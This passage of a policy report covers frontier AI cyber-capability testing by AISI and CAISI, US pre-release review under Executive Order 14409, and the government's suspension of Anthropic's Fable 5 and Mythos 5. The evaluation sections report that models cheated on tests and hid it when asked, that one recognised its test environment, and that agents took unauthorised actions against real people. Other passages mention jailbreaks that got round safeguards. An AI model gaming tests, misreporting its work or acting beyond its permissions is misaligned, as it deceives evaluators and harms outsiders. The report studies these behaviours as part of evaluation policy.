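The two estimates may differ partly because they start from different dates. The chart in AISI's 2025 report goes back to early 2023 models. The February estimate begins in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Lyptus Research, a separate group that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, found a similar pattern. Its doubling time was 9.8 months measured from 2019 and 5.7 months measured from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

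The faster estimate is fairly robust. When AISI left out any single model released before Mythos Preview, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, using METR's data.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could no longer measure them properly. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. When a model hardly ever fails, the data do not show how long tasks must be before its success rate starts to fall, so the estimated horizon could be almost any large number. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

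### Putting models on one scale

CAISI has a different problem, because it wants to compare models that did not all take the same tests. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude exams. The idea is to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In CAISI's version, model *i* has ability θᵢ, task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is:

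pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When a model's ability score equals a task's difficulty score, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. A computer searches for the scores that best fit the actual results. Tasks that only strong models solve get high difficulty scores, and models that solve them get high ability scores. Once the difficulty scores are known, CAISI can estimate a new model's ability by testing it on only some of the tasks.

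CAISI presents the results on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, as in chess ratings. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are one to one. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, so it solves the task 91 percent of the time, while a model rated 400 points lower solves it 9 percent of the time.

The formula assumes that a single number can describe cyber ability, but CAISI's figures show the limits of that assumption. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent at developing exploits, far ahead of GPT-5.5's 41 percent. On the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and Mythos Preview 66 percent, a gap small enough to be chance. An official worried about attacks on browsers would rank the two models differently from one who looks only at a combined score. The scale also measures only relative ability,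 so it shows which of two models is stronger and by how much, but not whether either could cause a particular harm, such as a power cut or a stolen database.

### From a test score to a real attack

In April, AISI warned that its ranges lacked the active defenders a real company would have, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff to notice an intruder and shut it out. The testers had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

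Peter Haigh, a senior technology official at Britain's NCSC, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it can get past a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, because it had no outdated systems and no staff who might give away a password, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy is therefore a serious warning for a company whose network nobody watches at night, but much weaker evidence about a bank with a security team on duty around the clock.

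Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Garrity's finding that attackers had used few of the flaws credited to AI by mid-2026 fits this view. However, the public had access only to a version of GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and a few months without a catastrophe are better evidence of how people used the model than of what it could do.

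#### The budget

A score also depends on how much computing the testers pay for. A bigger budget rarely helped older models, which soon got stuck, but newer ones keep making progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026, found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a human would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model that has only run out of tokens appears to lack an ability. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

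AISI's standard limit for time horizons is 2.5 million tokens per task. The best models had a horizon of about two hours with that limit and about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. The higher figure is partly a projection, since the longest task that AISI described in May takes 12 hours. The trend over the previous year was about 60 percent steeper with the higher limit. AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare old and new models, and because the newest models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon.

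The larger budget is more relevant for judging danger. An attacker who wants to get into a particular company will not stop at 2.5 million tokens if another $100 might be enough. Better scaffolds can also raise a model's success rate. When AISI improved the scaffold it used with a leading model in 2025, the model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points, and the new scaffold matched the old one's success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens. AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

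#### Safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add separate filters to block those requests. When AISI and CAISI test ability, they usually ask developers to turn the filters off, so the scores measure what a model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get it to do. Criminals mostly use the public version, but someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards has something closer to the tested version. By December 2025, AISI had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

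Tests of a model's safeguards can mislead because the results depend heavily on how the tester words the request. In CAISI's test, for instance, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-development tasks, which do not mention a victim.

#### Cheating and recognising the test

Models sometimes cheat to reach the flag, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating had attempted it. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

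Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI's staff read the records of runs before publishing, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has affected the published scores. When models were asked what they had done, their answers did not reliably disclose the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

A test can also understate a model's ability, because a model that recognises the test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In its 2025 report, AISI wrote that models could sometimes do this when told to, but that it had no evidence of a model trying it unprompted. Models can recognise a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out which organisation was running the environment, despite precautions.

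Models may also misjudge where a test ends. In July 2026, several agents trying to solve a range used their internet access to take unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber filters and had set up some tasks incorrectly, so that they seemed impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI said in its *Incident Report* that it could not be certain whether the main agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring. It was able to resume most of its testing around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Realistic tests give better information about a model, but they can also put outsiders at risk.

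### Deciding when a model is too capable

To act on test results, a developer or government has to decide at what point a model needs extra precautions. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to set this threshold. Computing power, which Biden's order used, is the easiest to measure. People care about the risk itself, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Most of the Forum's members compromise by basing their thresholds on what a model can do, while Meta bases its on particular harmful outcomes.

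The details vary, but most of these thresholds require stronger safeguards before the release of a model that gives people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, or that can carry out a whole attack by itself. The table summarises one threshold for each developer as of January 2026.

| Developer | Threshold, in summary | Terms that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | "material" help |
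| Anthropic | Improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | "significantly" |
| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm | "sufficient" help, "severe scale" |
| Meta | Breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help | "best-practice-protected" |
| Microsoft ("high" level) | Helps a person of low to medium skill carry out very disruptive attacks | "meaningful" help |
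| OpenAI ("high" level) | Automates whole operations against protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "reasonably hardened" |

The Forum acknowledges that each developer has to decide what words such as "significant" mean, which makes their thresholds hard to compare. It recommends that developers work backwards from an attack by listing the steps an attacker has to take, identifying those that stop most people, and testing whether the model makes those steps much easier than existing tools do. It also recommends combining several tests, because no single one is conclusive. The Forum notes that most thresholds concern unskilled attackers and barely cover well-funded professional groups, which could do the most harm.

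Zero Energy shows how hard it is to apply such wording. OpenAI has a higher "critical" level for a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. AISI gave the two Astra models only a goal, and they devised new techniques against a network that AISI had hardened. Whether they reached the critical level depends on whether a network with no security staff and one password protection switched off counts as hardened. The Forum found little agreement on what good protection is, so careful readers could disagree about the same results.

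A threshold set as a number instead of in words would still require judgement. Suppose a government decided that any model with a time horizon of at least eight hours at 80 percent success needed special handling. By AISI's estimates from summer 2026, the best models were well below that line with 2.5 million tokens per task and well above it with 50 million. The government would have to choose the token budget, the success rate, the tasks and the time horizon. It would also have to weigh the risk that a low threshold keeps a useful tool from defenders against the risk that a high one lets a dangerous model through. Outsiders cannot check how US officials made these choices for the classified threshold under Order 14409.

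## How does the United States review models before release?

American developers can voluntarily show the government an unreleased model in two ways. CAISI, under its present and earlier names, has tested models since 2024 through agreements with individual companies. In August 2026, several agencies completed a second procedure under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which focuses on cyber abilities and leaves the central decision to the director of the NSA.

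### The agreements with CAISI

The first agreements date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. They covered access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would also work with each company to study how to measure and reduce risks, and with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

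That November, the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). No single agency has the expertise to test for cyber, nuclear and biological dangers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Pentagon, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The members jointly develop tests and carry out risk assessments and red-team exercises. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

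Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. In a Commerce Department statement, he complained that regulations had been used "under the guise of national security", but he kept the centre as the industry's main contact in government. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

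By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

Within six days of the announcement, the Commerce Department had removed it from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The agreements survived. In June, *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still counted all five developers as having one. But the agreements are vulnerable because CAISI has no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's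 *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes. Members of Congress have drafted bills to give it that standing, but Congress had passed none by May.

### A model's path through section 3

A developer that wants to use the second procedure can start by asking, while its model is still in development, whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials decide this using the order's classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work on the benchmark and consult the White House and the Commerce Department. They share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how close its model came to the threshold.

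The director of the NSA then makes the decision, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Pentagon. The text in the Federal Register doesn't make clear whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold, judging an individual model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that the same official would write the standard and apply it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The federation wants the assessments checked by research centres that already work for the Pentagon and don't depend on the developers for money, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the federation accepts that the extra check would take time and resources.

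If the model counts as covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The conditions of access have to protect the company's trade secrets and guard against hackers and "insider risk", the chance that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model. These risks are serious because the government may be holding a model without its safeguards.

The developer and the government also choose trusted partners together, and these organisations get the model early so that they can repair their defences. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that roughly 100 organisations had early access in August and that officials had published no criteria for choosing them. Early access is also commercially valuable, and De Mooy fears that smaller firms and researchers will never be able to negotiate for it.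 The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

Section 3 does not let officials approve or refuse a release. De Mooy points out that nobody has defined when the 30 days begin, on what grounds officials can extend them, or what happens when they run out. De Mooy proposes letting the developer release the model when the period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

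| | Agreements with CAISI | Section 3 of Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A separate agreement with each developer | One framework that developers can choose to use |
| Who runs it | CAISI, with help from the TRAINS agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the main decision left to the NSA's director |
| Dangers tested | Cyber, biological, chemical and other national security risks | Cyber abilities |
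| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Secrecy | CAISI published some results until 2026 | Classified benchmark and threshold, unpublished framework |

CSIS thought the order largely extended existing practice to more agencies, and doubted that it would change how developers deal with the government. But the two procedures differ in who controls the findings. Under the agreements, a civilian centre with a record of publishing its results does the testing, whereas section 3 gives the main judgement, based on a secret test, to an intelligence agency.

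### Thirty days before what?

Under the executive order, developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. News reports often wrongly count the 30 days back from public release, including Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), which described them as "pre-public access", and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). BGR (2026), a lobbying firm's summary for its clients, describes the timing correctly.

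Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and software makers on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The government's 30 days would begin on 1 September, three months before the public gets the model. If the 30 days instead led up to the public release, they would begin on 1 November, a month after the banks and software makers got the model.

Some models are never released to the public. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, a model like that would have no review date, even though this is the kind of model that prompted the order. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still meet the terms.

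Officials may be applying the rule differently in practice. At meetings in August, they encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to people quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A nearly finished model gives testers a better idea of what customers will get, but leaves less time to act on what they find. If partners already have the model by then, the review also comes too late to help companies choose them.

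### How 90 days became 30

The draft that Trump was due to sign in May allowed the government up to 90 days to review a model before its release to other trusted partners. Some AI companies wanted 14 days, according to a CNN report cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign and called for more government oversight of "potentially dangerous" models.

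Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. The administration was sharply split over giving the intelligence agencies a bigger role, according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. The National Cyber Director proposed a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lawfare. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines, but others in the White House and the industry resisted.

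On 21 May, Trump called off the signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the draft, cites Politico's report that David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, spoke to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly told him that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also lobbied against the order. Other outlets named Elon Musk, who denied pressing Trump to shelve the order, according to PYMNTS.

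*White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) gives a more mundane explanation for the delay, citing several people who said that a number of technology executives could not get to the ceremony. Both accounts may be true, but later events suggest that the objections mattered more. Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, so he did not need an audience of executives, and the main change was the shorter access period that the industry had asked for.

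BGR found only one other notable change to the text, which added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry. Sacks's fear that a voluntary system would become compulsory applied equally to the order that Trump signed.

### The unpublished framework

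The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the procedure, which officials call the framework. On 3 August, the White House said they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a group of companies including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini reported that various smaller companies also attended, but a source told Nolan (2026) that only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework came up (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

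The White House decided not to publish its framework for testing AI models. Companies without an invitation didn't know what it contained, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September 2026, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

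#### What has leaked

The public knows about the framework's contents only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Trump's order defines a covered model by its cyber abilities alone and does not exclude open-weight models. The agencies therefore seem to have narrowed the order by leaving out open-weight models, and may have widened it to include national security risks other than cyber.

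The government will keep the models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration will take part in the reviews. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. This probably refers to government employees, because the order requires protection against insider risk as a condition of the government's access and does not address how a company uses its own model. Nolan instead took it to mean the developer's own staff, which would significantly restrict internal use of unreleased models.

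#### Open-weight models

Leaving out open-weight models creates a gap. Nobody can recall an open model, so the only chance to act on what testers find is before its release. The framework reportedly also cannot be read as restricting open models after release.

One defence of exempting open models is that the framework could never have reached the ones that worry Washington most, because Chinese companies make them. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argues in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a system built on voluntary cooperation was never suited to Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen, and that the government would have to limit access to them or control what agencies buy. That addresses Chinese models, but it does not explain why American developers of open models should be exempt. Officials told companies that they might include open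 models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

Smaller developers are divided about the exemption. They would face fewer obstacles than the market leaders, which could help them catch up. But some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. A review meant to find dangerous models could therefore become a mark of quality that only large companies can get.

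#### The case for secrecy and the objections

Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say that the document is still changing. The strongest argument for secrecy is that rivals could learn from a published benchmark which abilities the NSA looks for, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, adds that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for attack as well as defence, and that a government would want to keep that advantage private. The columnist also thinks there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

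These arguments apply much better to the benchmark than to the procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. That is true, but it is not a reason to withhold the framework.

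De Mooy notes that export controls for decades combined public limits with secret assessment methods. The government published the technical limits above which encryption products and computer chips needed a licence, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its methods of assessment classified. Companies could still work out whether the rules applied to them. De Mooy wants the government to do the same for AI by naming the kinds of ability that trigger a review, and to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. De Mooy also wants developers that disagree with a decision to get written reasons and a right of appeal.

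This would be harder for AI than for encryption because a model's measured cyber ability depends on the testers' budget and tools, while the length of a key is a fixed number that anyone can check. A published description would probably have to be in words, and would be as vague as the developers' own thresholds, but a small company would still know more than it does now.

The objections came from across the political spectrum. Adam Thierer of R Street, which favours light regulation, feared a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that Congress and the public could question it. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested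 the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that agencies' final decisions are public records.

### CAISI's money, leaders and independence

CAISI is small for the job of testing models. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Good tests are expensive to build and can soon become too easy, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

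CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Burns had given up Anthropic shares to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. According to CyberScoop, NIST director Arvind Raman then also became acting director of CAISI. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

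The offices that share the work under section 3 have had problems. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Cairncross's head of policy was planning to leave. The order also expanded cyber hiring through the federal Tech Force programme, but it had hired only ten people by early June, according to Washington Technology. In August, the television station KEYT reported that much of the industry still wanted CAISI as its main contact because of CAISI's technical expertise and existing agreements.

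By then, CAISI's public role had shrunk. In June, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about the reports (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI still published some findings after the reported instruction, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that cover tests from July. But in November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

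The centre has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics worry that political staff could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan experts should make such important decisions. Others reply that a small centre inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and that being closer to the president could give it more influence and perhaps more money.

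The record so far favours the critics. The centre lost Burns as director within days over reported White House concerns, and the administration reportedly stopped its publications. There is no sign yet of a bigger budget, though the arrangement is new and money may follow. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but because the centre no longer publishes its results, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

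Outside testing firms are a limited substitute for government testing. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluators, but the companies can restrict what those evaluators see or stop using them, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what role is left for government testing if developers are also encouraged to build their own evaluation systems and hire their own evaluators.

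## Is the American review voluntary in practice?

Section 3 of Order 14409, which sets up the review, states that "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a compulsory licence for AI models. That limit applies only to section 3. According to the text in the Federal Register, the order leaves agencies every power they have under other laws, and nobody can enforce it in court. Officials could therefore comply with section 3 and still stop a model by other legal means, as they did ten days after Trump signed the order.

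In May, when Trump called off the first signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that without a settled procedure, a White House under pressure would improvise when a dangerous model appeared, and would probably overreach. They thought the draft was about as mild as federal action on frontier models could be.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive use. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and that officials had not objected.

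Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with people on various sides. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

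On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

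### The legal power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, tell a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he cited. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China or Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

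The Commerce Department had never used these powers this way. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights, but Anthropic's customers receive only answers from the company's servers, never the weights. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to restrict all foreigners.

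Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. In a separate letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had skipped the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before controlling an emerging technology. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, which left the courts little time to rule on them.

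### Conflicting accounts of the reason

David Sacks, who still advises Trump, gave the administration's side in a post on X. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the post and a second possible motive. Anthropic responded to the order the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

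| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the jailbreak was | It gave access to dangerous cyber abilities (Herrera and Nolan) | It revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find (Anthropic) |
| How the company reacted | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem (Sacks, in Albergotti) | Officials set a 90-minute deadline without explaining the threat (company source, in Axios) |
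| Chinese access | Officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos (unnamed source, in Albergotti) | Officials never mentioned this in the talks about the jailbreak (spokesperson, in Albergotti) |
| Basis for the decision | The government's own risk assessment, and not a phone call (Kessler, in S&P Global) | Apparently one report, which the government described only verbally (Anthropic) |

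The evidence on the jailbreak itself favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but other experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Spencer Fane.

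However, the jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the restrictions. It concerned Fable's safeguards, yet Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and a small group of users. An earlier dispute helps to explain this. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic promptly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. Press reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

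### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, giving an approved list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, access to Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

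Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, which makes it harder to understand why the original ones justified a worldwide shutdown.

The company also promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for current and future releases. It offered government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, as well as staff help and a share of its computing power. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for this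 decision and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic had shared models with government testers by choice for nearly two years and could still refuse, but if it did, it now risked losing its customers again.

Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid an open dispute with the government. Investors would not want a company whose main product the government might switch off.

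### A request to OpenAI

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and received feedback. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version of the model had not reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

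OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". There is no public evidence that anyone threatened the company, and it had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline. But it agreed to the limits two weeks after Anthropic, its main rival, lost its two best models, so it had good reason to think that refusing would harm its business. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

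In July, a congressman asked Kessler, the official in charge of export licences, whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the procedure in Trump's order. Although Trump had promised not to create a licence requirement, Kessler was presenting export licences as the alternative to taking part.

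Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, argued that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. The administration's defenders can reply that it intervened only over exceptionally capable models and lifted the restrictions within weeks. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that Congress had not set out a fair and transparent process for doing so. Kessler's answer did not address this.

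### Procurement, regulators and liability

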